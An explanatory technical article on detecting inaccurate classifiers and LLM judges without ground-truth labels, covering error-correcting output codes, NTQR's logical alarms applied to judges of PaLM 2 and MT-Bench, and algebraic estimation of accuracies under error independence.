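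Of the 128 seven-bit words, only 32 are codewords or one bit flip away from a codeword. A cautious program would accept or correct those 32 and reject the other 96. *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023) similarly recommends an option to reject outputs that are far from every class. Dietterich and Bakiri instead measured confidence by how much closer the nearest codeword was than the second nearest.

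In their experiments, decision trees trained with such codes were significantly more accurate than ordinary ones on six of eight datasets. In pronouncing English words, accuracy per letter rose from 70.0% to 74.3%. This success was somewhat puzzling, because the code can correct errors only if few classifiers are wrong at once, and these classifiers had all learned from the same examples by the same method. Dietterich and Bakiri suggested that asking each classifier a different question might make their errors less alike, but they left the explanation open.

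In *The Reliability Function of Error-Correcting Output Codes with Noisy Binary Classifiers*, Kumoi, Yagi and colleagues (2026) compared such a program with an ideal classifier that always chooses the most probable class. When the noise in the classifiers' probability estimates is independent, the program's extra errors can vanish only if the distance between the codewords of the two most likely classes keeps growing. They proved that the extra errors do vanish under this condition for several families of codes. But if part of the noise is attached to the classes themselves, so that, for example, every classifier overrates "dog" on the same picture, some extra errors remain whatever code the program uses.

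## Raising an alarm from the vote counts of a whole test

A split vote proves that at least one checker made a mistake, but even good checkers make some mistakes on a long test. A monitor is more likely to want to know whether any checker is too inaccurate to use. In the alarm that Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues designed for this purpose, the monitor first chooses a required accuracy, and the alarm goes off only if no possible answer key would let every checker meet it.

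Their example requirement concerns label accuracy, the share of items with a given true label that a member answers correctly. Every member must get more than half of the A items and more than half of the B items right. A useless checker could still get a high overall score. Somebody who rejected all 281 of PaLM 2's answers without reading them would be right on 237, or 84%, but would recognise none of the correct answers. In a multiple-choice exam, where the letters have no fixed meaning, accuracy on each letter is not very informative. For such exams, NTQR's *Formal Verification of Unsupervised Evaluations*, part of the documentation for a software package that implements the alarm, recommends a requirement on the total grade.

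The alarm uses only the number of times each member gave each label, so the monitor does not have to record which items the answers belong to.

### One equation for each member

Suppose a test has Q items, of which Q(A) have the true label A and Q(B) have the true label B. One member answers A on n(A) items, and it gets c(A) of the A items and c(B) of the B items right. Of these numbers, the monitor knows only Q and n(A).

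Every A that the member gives is either a right answer to an A item or a wrong answer to a B item. The member gets Q(B) − c(B) of the B items wrong, so

n(A) = c(A) + Q(B) − c(B).

According to the answer key for the PaLM 2 test, Claude Haiku rejected 136 of the 237 wrong answers and accepted 34 of the 44 right ones. The equation gives 136 + 44 − 34 = 146, which matches the number of times it answered A. Counting the Bs adds no information because it leads to an equivalent equation.

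Before anyone looks at a member's answers, the three unknowns Q(A), c(A) and c(B) can take (Q + 1)(Q + 2)(Q + 3)/6 combinations, or 3,777,484 for 281 items. Claude Haiku's 146 As and 135 Bs reduce these to 147 × 136 = 19,992, because any number of its As from 0 to 146 could be right, and any number of its Bs from 0 to 135. These combinations include a perfect score and a score of zero. One member's totals can therefore never set off the alarm, so the monitor needs at least two members.

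### Trying every possible total

Two members who take the same test share one answer key, so Q(A) must have the same value in both of their equations. This value is unknown, but it is a whole number from 0 to Q. For each possible value, the alarm computes which numbers of correct answers would fit each member's totals. If no value of Q(A) allows every member to meet the requirement, at least one member misses it.

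Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues illustrate one step of this procedure with a test of 100 items, on which one member answers A 60 times and another 20 times. If A is the correct answer to 60 items, the second member labelled at most a third of them correctly, so it fails the 50% requirement.

But the alarm has to check the other possible totals too. Suppose there are only 30 A items. The member with 60 As could have labelled all 30 correctly and 40 of the 70 B items correctly, or 57%. The member with 20 As could have labelled 20 of the 30 A items correctly, or 67%, and all the B items correctly. Both would meet the requirement, so the alarm stays silent.

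These are the best scores that the members could have at that total. The most A items a member can get right is the number of A items or the number of As it gave, whichever is smaller. The same is true for B, and a member can reach both maximums at once. If it gave fewer As than there are A items, for example, all its As may be right, and its only mistakes are then A items that it called B. With three or more labels, a member can still reach every maximum at once, because it can give its surplus labels to the items that remain.

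### A shorter test

The best scores lead to a shortcut that does not appear in the published papers. Let x be the accuracy that every member must exceed on every label. A member that gave a label l n(l) times can exceed x on that label only if n(l) is greater than x × Q(l). The member that used the label least has the most trouble meeting this condition. If m(l) is the fewest times that any member gave label l, all the members can meet the requirement only if

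m(l) > x × Q(l)

for every label that occurs in the key.

This limits Q(l) to the largest whole number below m(l)/x, or to 0 if some member never used the label. The monitor adds up the limits for all the labels. If the sum is less than Q, no key is possible and the alarm goes off. If the sum is Q or more, the monitor can lower limits where needed until they add up to Q, which gives label totals at which every member could pass. The test therefore gives the same result as the full scan.

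At x = 50%, the limit for each label is 2m(l) − 1. In the example with 100 items, the smallest count of As is 20 and the smallest count of Bs is 40, so the limits are 39 and 79. Their sum is 118, which is more than 100, so the alarm does not go off.

With two labels, the test reduces to a simple comparison. The member with the most As has the fewest Bs, so m(A) + m(B) = Q − D, where D is the difference between the largest and smallest number of As. The requirement implies that m(A) + m(B) is greater than xQ. The alarm must therefore go off if

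D ≥ (1 − x)Q.

The alarm can also go off when D is slightly below (1 − x)Q, because Q(A) and Q(B) have to be whole numbers. On a test of 281 items with a 50% requirement, (1 − x)Q is 140.5, but a difference of 140 is enough to set off the alarm.

In a two-label ensemble of any size, the alarm depends only on the members with the most and the fewest A votes, so adding a member whose total falls between theirs doesn't change whether the alarm goes off.

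The NTQR software package, by Corrada-Emmanuel, Walker Lee and Adam Sloat, carries out the full scan, so it provides an independent check on the shortcut. The examples in NTQR's *Logical Alarms for Misaligned Classifiers* use ten items and a 50% requirement. In one of them, one member answers A twice and the other three times. The shortcut limits A to 3 items and B to 13, so both members can pass if the key has 0, 1, 2 or 3 As, and the software lists the same four totals. In a three-label example, the members' totals are (5, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 5). The limits are 3, 5 and 3, which leave only three possible keys: (2, 5, 3), (3, 4, 3) and (3, 5, 2). The software lists the same three. The shortcut also matches the software's results in the remaining two examples.

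The shortcut saves little work with two labels, since a scan of 281 items has only 282 totals to try. With five labels and 100 items there are about 4.6 million, but for a requirement on each label, five divisions and an addition are enough. NTQR's *Logic tools to make your AI safer* announces a faster version of the alarm based on linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution that satisfies a set of linear conditions.

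### The judges of PaLM 2

The arithmetic data come from a set of 300 problems that includes PaLM 2's reasoning and answers. NTQR's *Evaluating LLMs that grade other LLMs* explains that the researchers dropped cases where correct reasoning led to a wrong answer or faulty reasoning led to a right one, which left 281. Claude Haiku answered A ("incorrect") 146 times, Mistral Large 27 times and GPT-4 Turbo 234 times. The table applies the shorter test to each pair, requiring more than 50% on each label.

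| Pair | Fewest As | Fewest Bs | Limit on A items | Limit on B items | Sum of limits | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku, Mistral Large | 27 | 135 | 53 | 269 | 322 | no |
| Claude Haiku, GPT-4 Turbo | 146 | 47 | 291 | 93 | 384 | no |
| Mistral Large, GPT-4 Turbo | 27 | 47 | 53 | 93 | 146 | yes |

Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues report that only Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo set off the alarm. Mistral Large rejected so few answers that it can meet the requirement only if PaLM 2 made at most 53 mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo accepted so few that it can meet the requirement only if PaLM 2 made at least 188, so they cannot both meet it.

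Both judges do fail the requirement, Mistral Large on the wrong answers and GPT-4 Turbo on the right ones. Their vote counts differ so much that the alarm would go off even if the requirement were only 27%, because the lowest A count and the lowest B count add up to 74 of the 281 items, or about 26%.

The other two pairs each contain a judge that fails the requirement, yet neither sets off the alarm. Claude Haiku and Mistral Large could both pass if PaLM 2 had made between 12 and 53 mistakes. It actually made 237, but that number isn't available to the monitor. A rough estimate would be enough. If past experience showed that PaLM 2 gets at least a fifth of such problems wrong, the true total would have to be 57 or more, and the alarm would go off. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues suggest using such outside information, and NTQR lets the user restrict the totals that the alarm tries.

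NTQR's documentation also proposes the reverse use, in which a monitor who trusts the judges estimates the contents of the answer key. If Claude Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo both met the requirement, PaLM 2 must have made at least 188 mistakes, which is true. But assuming that Claude Haiku and Mistral Large met it implies that PaLM 2 made at most 53, which is badly wrong. The monitor can't tell from either pair's totals which estimate to believe.

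If the monitor has recorded the answers item by item, it can also assess a pair of judges by counting their disagreements. Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo disagreed on 209 of the 281 items. With only two possible labels, exactly one of them was wrong on each of those items, so they made at least 209 errors between them, and one of them made at least 105. That judge was right on at most 176 items, or 63%. According to the answer key, Mistral Large made 212 errors and GPT-4 Turbo made 49.

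This bound concerns overall accuracy instead of accuracy on each label, but here the totals give almost the same result. Each disagreement changes the difference between the judges' numbers of As by one, so a difference of 207 requires at least 207 disagreements, and one judge must have made at least 104 errors. The results are close because nearly all the disagreements went the same way. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 208 answers that Mistral Large accepted, and the reverse happened only once.

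### Recomputing the MT-Bench example

Corrada-Emmanuel applied the alarm to a three-label test in September 2025. Two graders, GPT-4 and the creators of MT-Bench, had each judged the same 25 pairs of replies as "model a", "model b" or "tie". The paper's text and table captions are inconsistent about which results belong to which grader, so the graders are called Grader 1 and Grader 2 here. The inconsistency does not affect the alarm, which treats both graders alike. Grader 1 chose "model a" 5 times, "model b" 10 times and "tie" 10 times. Grader 2 chose "model a" 4 times, "model b" 18 times and "tie" 3 times.

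The paper reports that these totals set off the alarm at a requirement of 50%. A month later, Corrada-Emmanuel reported that any requirement above 46% would set it off. The shorter test contradicts both results. The fewest uses of each label are 4, 10 and 3, which at 50% give limits of 7, 19 and 5. These add up to 31, more than the 25 test items, so the alarm should not go off.

An explicit answer key settles the question without the shorter test. The September paper lists how often each pair of answers occurred, and the last column of the table here assigns a correct label to each item.

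| Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Items | Label in this key |
|---|---|---|---|
| model a | model a | 3 | model a |
| model a | model b | 2 | model a |
| tie | model a | 1 | model a |
| model b | model b | 10 | model b |
| tie | model b | 5 | model b |
| tie | model b | 1 | tie |
| tie | tie | 3 | tie |

The key contains 6 items labelled "model a", 15 labelled "model b" and 4 ties. Against it, the graders score as follows.

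| True label | Grader 1 | Grader 2 |
|---|---|---|
| model a | 5 of 6 (83%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| model b | 10 of 15 (67%) | 15 of 15 (100%) |
| tie | 4 of 4 (100%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |

Under this answer key, both graders get at least two thirds of the items right on every label. The key need not be the true one, but since it is possible, the graders' answers do not rule out that both meet a requirement of 46%, 50% or any other figure below two thirds.

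If each grader must score more than two thirds on each label, the limits fall to 5, 14 and 4. These add up to 23, which sets off the alarm. The graders' disagreement therefore proves that at least one of them scored two thirds or less on some label.

The September paper illustrates its result with a key that has 8, 9 and 8 items of the three kinds. Grader 2 fails at that total, because its 4 answers of "model a" could be correct for at most half of the 8 items of that kind. But an alarm requires a failure at all 351 possible totals, and with a 50% threshold both graders can pass at 27 of them.

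By the human experts' key, both graders did fall short of 50%. Grader 1 was right on only 1 of the 4 items labelled "model a", and Grader 2 on only 1 of the 7 ties. A warning would therefore have been true, but the graders' answers alone could not have justified it. This matters because the alarm's main attraction is that it should never go off without proof.

The discrepancy is also a reason to be cautious about the evidence as a whole, which consists of small demonstrations from one research group. Apart from examples with invented answers, the group tested the alarm on the 281 arithmetic problems and these 25 comparisons. Neither test measures how often the alarm would catch inadequate judges in ordinary use. On a page about verifying the group's software, NTQR, its author writes that the verification is "patchy and needs more work", and the package's front page recommends it only for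 research and education.

### When equal totals hide disagreement

The alarm cannot detect disagreement that leaves the totals unchanged. Corrada-Emmanuel gives the example of two judges who each answer "model a" 10 times and "tie" 10 times on a test of 20 items. They may have disagreed on every item, with one answering "tie" whenever the other answered "model a", but their totals would still allow both to have perfect scores.

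The two judges never agree, so at most one of them is right on any item. If the key labels 12 items "model a", for example, the judges have at most 12 correct answers between them on those items, so they cannot both have more than 6. The same holds for every label and every possible key, so at least one judge fails a requirement to get more than 50% right.

A milder case occurred when the researchers repeated the PaLM 2 test with Google's Gemini Pro in place of Claude Haiku. Gemini Pro and Mistral Large each rejected 27 answers, but only 2 of these were the same. They therefore disagreed on 50 answers, so at least one of them made 25 or more errors. This minimum is far below their actual error counts, 222 and 212, because both accepted the same 192 wrong answers.

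Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues turn pair counts into a further equation for two labels. Write c₁(A) and c₂(A) for the numbers of A items that the two members get right, n₁(A) and n₂(A) for their numbers of As, and n(A, A) for the number of items on which both answer A. To find how many B items both get right, subtract from Q(B) every B item that at least one member calls A. Adding the two members' wrong As counts an item twice if both made the mistake, so the calculation has to add those items back once. After rearranging, the number of items on which both members are right is

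Q(B) − n₁(A) − n₂(A) + n(A, A) + c₁(A) + c₂(A).

For Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo, this gives 44 − 27 − 234 + 26 + 26 + 211 = 46. The two models were indeed both right on 46 items, 26 with true label A and 20 with true label B.

The equation helps because its result can't be negative. If PaLM 2 made 237 mistakes, the judges' totals alone would allow Mistral Large to have recognised none of them and GPT-4 Turbo 190. The equation would then give 44 − 27 − 234 + 26 + 0 + 190 = −1, so the pair counts rule out this combination, although it is only at the edge of the range the totals allow. The alarms in NTQR use the totals but not yet the pair counts.

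### Why a good member no longer guarantees an alarm

On a single item, one correct member always exposes a wrong one, but on a whole test, one classifier behaving correctly out of three does not always set off the alarm. NTQR's documentation claims that it does. In one test, Claude Haiku, Mistral Large and Gemini Pro answered A 146, 27 and 27 times on the same items. Claude Haiku met the 50% requirement on both labels, while the other two recognised only 11% and 9% of PaLM 2's mistakes. The largest difference between their totals is 119, short of the 140 needed, so the alarm does not go off.

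The alarm can miss a failing member even when another member is perfect. Suppose two doctors examine 100 scans, of which 50 show a disease. The first doctor labels every scan correctly. The second finds only one diseased scan and labels the other 99 healthy. The alarm has to allow for an answer key in which that one scan is the only diseased one. Under this key, the second doctor is correct on every scan, while the first finds the diseased scan and labels 50 of the 99 healthy ones correctly, or 50.5%. The alarm stays silent because both doctors exceed 50% on each label under this key.

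Recording the answers item by item would not help, because this key is compatible with every answer the doctors gave. More information about the patients would help. If at least two scans were known to show the disease, the careless doctor could have found at most half of them, and the alarm would go off.

A stricter requirement makes the alarm more sensitive. If both doctors must exceed 90% accuracy on each label, the alarm goes off once the second doctor misses 10 of the 50 diseased scans and makes no other mistakes. If the second doctor misses only 6 to 9, their accuracy on diseased scans is 82% to 88%, which still fails the requirement but does not set off the alarm.

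A monitor can also miss violations of a requirement on overall accuracy, even when it has all the members' answers. Suppose one member is perfect and another makes d errors, so they disagree on exactly d items. The monitor cannot rule out an answer key that agrees with each member on half of these items, which would give each of them d/2 errors.

If each member must be right on at least 90 of 100 items, each may make up to 10 errors. When a faulty member with 20 errors is compared with a perfect one, their votes don't prove a violation, because some answer key would give each of them exactly 10 errors. With 21 errors, any key would give at least one of them 11 or more. The votes therefore prove a violation only if the faulty member's accuracy is below 80%.

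We can state the same limit using Hamming distance, the number of places where two strings of symbols differ. Here the strings are the members' lists of answers. If each member may make up to k errors, a suitable key must differ from each list in at most k places. For two members, such a key exists exactly when their lists differ in at most 2k places, since the key can then match one list in about half of the places where they differ and the other list in the rest.

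Adding more perfect members does not remove this limit. If one member makes 20 errors and the other two make none, the answer key that splits the 20 disputed items equally still gives each of the three members 10 errors. The majority is right in this case, but the alarm does not rely on the majority being right, and the two members who agree might have made the same 10 mistakes.

A second faulty member can set off an alarm that one alone would not. Suppose the panel has one perfect member and two that each make 12 errors in 100 two-label items. Each faulty member disagrees with the perfect one on 12 items, but an answer key could assign 6 errors to each of the pair, leaving both within the 90% requirement. If the faulty members' mistakes fall on different items, they disagree with each other on 24, so at least one of them must have made 12 or more errors and violated the requirement. The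 alarm does not go off if they make their mistakes on the same items, because they then agree with each other on all 100.

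## How three independent checkers can be graded without an answer key

The alarms described so far can prove that a panel contains a failing member, but they can't be used to grade each member. Grading becomes possible if we also assume error independence, which means that among items with the same true label, one member's mistakes are unrelated to the others'. Under this assumption, the votes of three members choosing between two labels are enough to estimate each member's accuracy, but the votes of two members are not.

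Suppose three members label 1,000 items, of which 250 have the true label A and 750 have the true label B. The first member is right on 80% of the A items and 60% of the B items, the second on 60% and 80%, and the third on 80% of both. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 38.4% of the A items, or 96 items. The table gives the results for all eight vote patterns, but a monitor has access to only the second column.

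| Vote pattern | Items | True label A | True label B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A, A) | 108 | 96 | 12 |
| (A, A, B) | 72 | 24 | 48 |
| (A, B, A) | 112 | 64 | 48 |
| (B, A, A) | 42 | 24 | 18 |
| (B, B, A) | 88 | 16 | 72 |
| (B, A, B) | 78 | 6 | 72 |
| (A, B, B) | 208 | 16 | 192 |
| (B, B, B) | 292 | 4 | 288 |

Let P(A) and P(B) be the prevalences of the two labels, and let member i have accuracy aᵢ on A items and bᵢ on B items. The pattern (A, B, A) arises when the item is an A and only the second member is wrong, or when the item is a B and only the second member is right. Its share of the test is therefore

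f(A, B, A) = P(A) a₁(1 − a₂)a₃ + P(B)(1 − b₁)b₂(1 − b₃).

In the example this is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.064 + 0.048, or 112 items in 1,000. Corrada-Emmanuel (2024), in *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems*, writes one such equation for each pattern and treats the eight equations as a code. The accuracies and the prevalence "encode" the vote counts, and grading the checkers means decoding the counts to recover the accuracies and the prevalence.

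### Why two members are too few

The pattern shares add up to 1, so the last one follows from the others. The unknowns are the prevalence and each checker's two accuracies.

| Members | Patterns | Independent equations | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 9 |

Very different two-member panels can produce the same vote counts. The first two members in the example vote (A, A) 180 times, (A, B) 320 times, (B, A) 120 times and (B, B) 380 times. The same four counts would result if the test had 500 A items instead of 250, the first member were right on 60% of each kind, and the second were right on 60% of the A items and every B item. The second member's accuracy on B items could therefore be 80% or 100%, and the votes can't show which. Even a monitor who knew the prevalence would have only three equations for the four unknown accuracies.

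Three members supply as many equations as unknowns, but the equations may still lack a definite solution because they multiply the unknowns together. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) cites a similar model with three hidden classes and four yes-or-no variables. It has 15 equations for 14 unknowns, yet infinitely many sets of values fit the same data. Finding out whether three members and two labels give a definite solution therefore requires solving the equations.

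### Solving for the prevalence

Corrada-Emmanuel solved them with computer algebra. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) uses covariances, which give the same answer in fewer steps.

Let f₁ be the share of items on which the first member votes B, f₁₂ the share on which the first two both vote B, and f₁₂₃ the share on which all three do. The covariance of the first two members is

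Δ₁₂ = f₁₂ − f₁f₂,

which measures how much more often they both vote B than they would if their votes were unrelated. The other pairs have covariances Δ₁₃ and Δ₂₃. The three-way covariance is

D = f₁₂₃ − f₁f₂f₃ − f₁Δ₂₃ − f₂Δ₁₃ − f₃Δ₁₂.

A monitor can compute all four from the vote counts. In the example, the members vote B on 50%, 70% and 65% of items, and the first two both vote B on 38%, so Δ₁₂ = 0.38 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.03. The other two pairs each have a covariance of 0.045, and D is −0.009.

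If errors are independent, two members' votes are unrelated among the A items and unrelated among the B items. Over the whole test they are still related, because both members tend to vote B when the item is a B. Write dᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢ − 1, which is how much more often member i votes B on B items than on A items. Then

Δ₁₂ = P(A)P(B) d₁d₂

and

D = P(A)P(B) (P(A) − P(B)) d₁d₂d₃.

Now let C be the product Δ₁₂Δ₁₃Δ₂₃. Since (P(A) − P(B))² + 4P(A)P(B) = 1, the accuracies cancel out of the ratio C/(D² + 4C), which leaves P(A)P(B). With P(B) = 1 − P(A), this gives a quadratic equation for the prevalence:

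(D² + 4C) P(A)² − (D² + 4C) P(A) + C = 0.

In the example, C is 0.00006075 and D² + 4C is 0.000324, so P(A)P(B) = 0.1875. The prevalence of A must be 25% or 75%.

Multiplying Δ₁₂ by Δ₁₃ and dividing by Δ₂₃ leaves P(A)P(B)d₁², which is 0.03 here, so d₁² = 0.16. If the prevalence is 25% and d₁ is 0.4, the vote shares give the first member's true accuracies. Its accuracy on A items is its share of A votes plus P(B)d₁, or 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 80%. Its accuracy on B items is its share of B votes plus P(A)d₁, or 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 60%.

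### The mirror solution

The other root leads to a second complete set of grades, which fits the votes equally well.

| | First solution | Mirror solution |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of A | 25% | 75% |
| First member on A, on B | 80%, 60% | 40%, 20% |
| Second member on A, on B | 60%, 80% | 20%, 40% |
| Third member on A, on B | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% |

Reversing every entry in the answer key always gives a second solution. The members' votes stay the same, but each one's correctness flips. The 250 A items become B items and the 750 B items become A items. Each group still contains the same items, so errors within it are still independent. A member that was right on 60% of the B items is now right on 40% of the A items. No amount of voting data can distinguish the two keys. Statisticians call this label swapping. Allman and colleagues count r! versions for r classes, so three labels give six.

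The votes alone don't determine which of the two solutions is correct, so Corrada-Emmanuel takes the one in which the six label accuracies have the larger sum, 4.4 against 1.6 in the example. This assumes only that the checkers are better than chance on the whole, meaning that d₁ + d₂ + d₃ is positive. Condorcet's theorem requires more of each checker. Mistral Large, for example, doesn't meet the theorem's requirement, but it counts as slightly better than chance here because it accepted 98% of PaLM 2's right answers and 89% of the wrong ones.

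*Algebraic Ground Truth Inference* (2020) justifies a similar choice by comparing it to decoding, where a receiver assumes that few bits flipped rather than many. In a panel built by competent engineers, the three members are more likely to all work than to all fail. Confidence in a single member is also enough to make the choice, because the mirror solution reverses all three together.

Knowledge of the test can also rule out one of the two solutions. A monitor who knows that a disease is rare can discard the solution in which most patients have it. But this does not help when the labels are about equally common. If exactly half the items are As, the quadratic has only one root, yet there are still two sets of accuracies. Corrada-Emmanuel's formulas for the accuracies also fail then, because they divide by D, which is zero, but the calculation with dᵢ still works.

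If the outside assumption is false, the grades are badly wrong. Three members with accuracies of 20% to 40% would get the first solution's grades of 60% to 80%, and no one could detect the mistake from their votes.

### A member that guesses

The method also fails when one of the three members is guessing, meaning that it votes B equally often on A items and B items, so d = 0. This includes a member that always gives the same answer. A guessing member's covariance with each of the other members is zero, so C and D are both zero and the quadratic becomes 0 = 0.

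Suppose a coin-tosser replaces the third member in the example and votes A on exactly half of the items in every group. The 180 items with (A, A) split into 90 with a third vote of A and 90 with a third vote of B, and the other counts split the same way. The answer keys with 250 and 500 A items both fit these counts, because the third vote adds no evidence beyond the first two.

This is a counterexample to the version of the result in *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020), which states that the equations have only two solutions if every pattern occurs at least once. Here every pattern occurs at least 30 times, but the equations still have more than two solutions. The theorem also needs the condition that no member is guessing, which Jaffe and colleagues include by requiring at least three members that differ from chance. The equations also have more than two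 solutions when every item in the test has the same true label, because all the covariances are then zero.

Exact guessing is rare, but a member that comes close to it also causes problems. The calculation divides by that member's small covariances, so minor irregularities in the counts can change the grades a great deal. Corrada-Emmanuel calls the points of exact guessing "blind spots" and shows that the effect of a slight dependence between errors is inversely proportional to the distance from them. A monitor can often recognise a weak member because its votes show almost no relation to the other members' votes. In a larger panel, the monitor can then leave that member out and grade the rest.

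### A test on employment records

Corrada-Emmanuel tried the method on records from the 2018 American Community Survey, a questionnaire that the US Census Bureau sends out every year. The task was to predict whether a person had a job from their other answers. Label A meant "not employed" and label B meant "employed".

To make the errors as independent as possible, Corrada-Emmanuel trained four small neural networks on different records and gave each one different attributes. Setting aside age, sex and race left 13 attributes, and each network received three. There are 200,200 ways to divide them, and a random search of about 100 found a suitable one. The networks all had the same design, with 416 adjustable numbers each.

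The experiment consisted of 4,000 tests of 20,000 records, at four different prevalences. Corrada-Emmanuel reports error correlations of around 0.01 to 0.02, measured as the covariance between two members' successes on items with the same true label. For comparison, two identical members with 60% accuracy would have a covariance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

The paper prints the counts for one test of three networks, together with the true labels.

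| Vote pattern | Records | True A | A by algebra | A by majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A, A) | 568 | 424 | 399 | 568 |
| (A, A, B) | 553 | 168 | 133 | 553 |
| (A, B, A) | 649 | 283 | 253 | 649 |
| (B, A, A) | 1,813 | 415 | 416 | 1,813 |
| (B, B, A) | 3,534 | 252 | 264 | 0 |
| (B, A, B) | 3,607 | 194 | 139 | 0 |
| (A, B, B) | 1,068 | 129 | 84 | 0 |
| (B, B, B) | 8,208 | 135 | 88 | 0 |
| Total | 20,000 | 2,000 | 1,776 | 3,583 |

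The true prevalence of A was 10.0%. The algebraic estimate is 8.9%, and treating the majority's answers as the key gives 17.9%. Solving the quadratic from the eight counts gives roots of 8.87% and 91.13%, the first of which confirms the algebraic estimate. The paper's closed formula gives the second root because it has a minus sign where it should have a plus for a panel that is better than chance.

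Adding up the appropriate rows gives each network's accuracy.

| Accuracy | True | Algebra | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network on A | 50.2% | 48.9% | 49.4% |
| Second network on A | 60.1% | 61.2% | 81.9% |
| Third network on A | 68.7% | 75.0% | 84.6% |
| First network on B | 89.8% | 89.2% | 93.5% |
| Second network on B | 70.3% | 70.1% | 78.0% |
| Third network on B | 71.2% | 71.3% | 78.5% |

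Five of the six algebraic estimates are within 1.5 percentage points of the truth, and the sixth is 6.3 points too high. Majority voting overstates five of the six accuracies, one by almost 22 points. It counts a network as wrong only when the other two outvote it, and in this test the majority was often wrong. Of the 3,583 records on which most networks voted A, 2,293 were actually Bs.

The algebraic estimates also help with labelling. They indicate that most records with two votes for A and one for B are Bs, so a monitor should accept A only when all three networks agree on it. This rule makes 1,720 mistakes, compared with 3,003 for majority voting. That comparison slightly overstates the benefit, since labelling every record B would produce only 2,000 mistakes.

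The networks' errors were very nearly independent in this test. Covariances calculated from the counts by true label were at most 0.009 among the 2,000 A items and 0.001 among the 18,000 B items. Independent errors would typically produce covariances of about 0.005 and 0.001 by chance. The result therefore shows how well the method can work under nearly ideal conditions, which required labelled training data and deliberate design.

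One table is not enough to establish how large the errors usually are, and in an earlier demonstration the algebraic method's advantage over majority voting was much smaller. Corrada-Emmanuel tested both on 1,000 artificial items, 400 of which were As. The algebraic method estimated 362 As, which was 38 too few, and majority voting estimated 443, which was 43 too many.

### Earlier ways of grading without labels

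Corrada-Emmanuel traces the algebraic result to a 2010 US patent, now lapsing, and thinks the patent office should not have granted it. The problem is older. In 1979, Dawid and Skene considered how to rate doctors who had reviewed the same patients' files when nobody knew the right conclusions.

Their method starts with a provisional key, usually the majority's answers, and uses it to estimate each doctor's error rates. It then uses those rates to revise the key, giving more weight to the more accurate doctors, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. In the example with 1,000 items, if the accuracies were correct, an item with the votes (A, B, A) would have a 64/112, or 57%, probability of being an A. Each round makes the observed votes more probable under the estimates. But the process can stop at estimates that no small change would improve, even though very different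 estimates would fit the votes better, so the result depends on the starting point.

*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) avoids this dependence by ranking members directly from their covariances. If errors are independent, each pair's covariance is the product of two numbers, one for each member, and each member's number is proportional to its dᵢ. In the example, the second member's covariance is 0.045 with the third member and 0.03 with the first, so d₃ must be 1.5 times d₁. The monitor can therefore rank the members without knowing the prevalence. A panel of ten has 45 pairs, and the method fits ten numbers whose products best match the 45 covariances.

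A ranking does not measure how good the best member is. Two-way covariances determine each dᵢ only up to a common factor that depends on the prevalence. Jaffe and colleagues used the three-way covariances to find that factor, then used it to find each member's accuracy on each label. Their equations reduce to the quadratic above when there are three members, and combine the evidence from every group of three when there are more.

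Corrada-Emmanuel's solution is exact if the checkers' errors are exactly independent on the items tested, but chance alone almost always produces some correlation between them. Jaffe and colleagues assume instead that the errors are independent in the long run. They prove that the estimation error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n items, so using four times as many items roughly halves it.

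### The dispute over the agreement equations

In 2014, Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, proposed a simpler calculation that uses only how often each pair of members agrees. Two members with two labels agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their overall error rates are e₁ and e₂, and both are wrong on a share e₁₂ of items, their rate of agreement is

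1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂.

This equation always holds. For three members with independent errors, Platanios and colleagues replace e₁₂ with e₁e₂, and do the same for the other pairs. They then solve the resulting three equations for the three error rates, assuming each rate is below one half.

Corrada-Emmanuel objects that the replacement is invalid. If the members' errors are independent among items with the same true label, a monitor can multiply their error rates within the A items and within the B items, but not across the whole test. This is because the overall rates mix the two kinds of item, and a member may find one kind harder than the other.

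The panel of three from the start of the section has overall error rates of 35%, 25% and 20%. The first two members are both wrong on 8% of the 250 A items (0.2 × 0.4) and 8% of the 750 B items (0.4 × 0.2), so they are both wrong on 8% of the whole test. If their errors were independent across the whole test, that figure would be 8.75% (0.35 × 0.25). The three pairs agree on 56%, 59% and 65% of items, from which the formula of Platanios and colleagues gives error rates of 36.6%, 27.6% and 16.5%. All three estimates are wrong, even though the errors are exactly independent within each label.

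The discrepancy can be much larger. Suppose half the items are As, and each of three members is right on every A item and on half of the B items. Each has an error rate of 25%, and any two are both wrong on 12.5% of the test, twice the product of their error rates (6.25%). Any two members agree on 75% of items, so the formula estimates their error rates at 14.6%.

Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues describe the formula as a mistake in the derivation. It would be fairer to say that it follows correctly from a different assumption, that errors are independent over the whole test. For members whose errors are independent within each label, the two assumptions agree for a given pair only if at least one of the two is equally accurate on both labels, because

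e₁₂ − e₁e₂ = P(A)P(B)(a₁ − b₁)(a₂ − b₂).

In the example, only the first pair violates this condition, but that makes all three estimates wrong. Most real classifiers are more accurate on one label than the other, so the objection matters in practice, but it does not affect the agreement equation.

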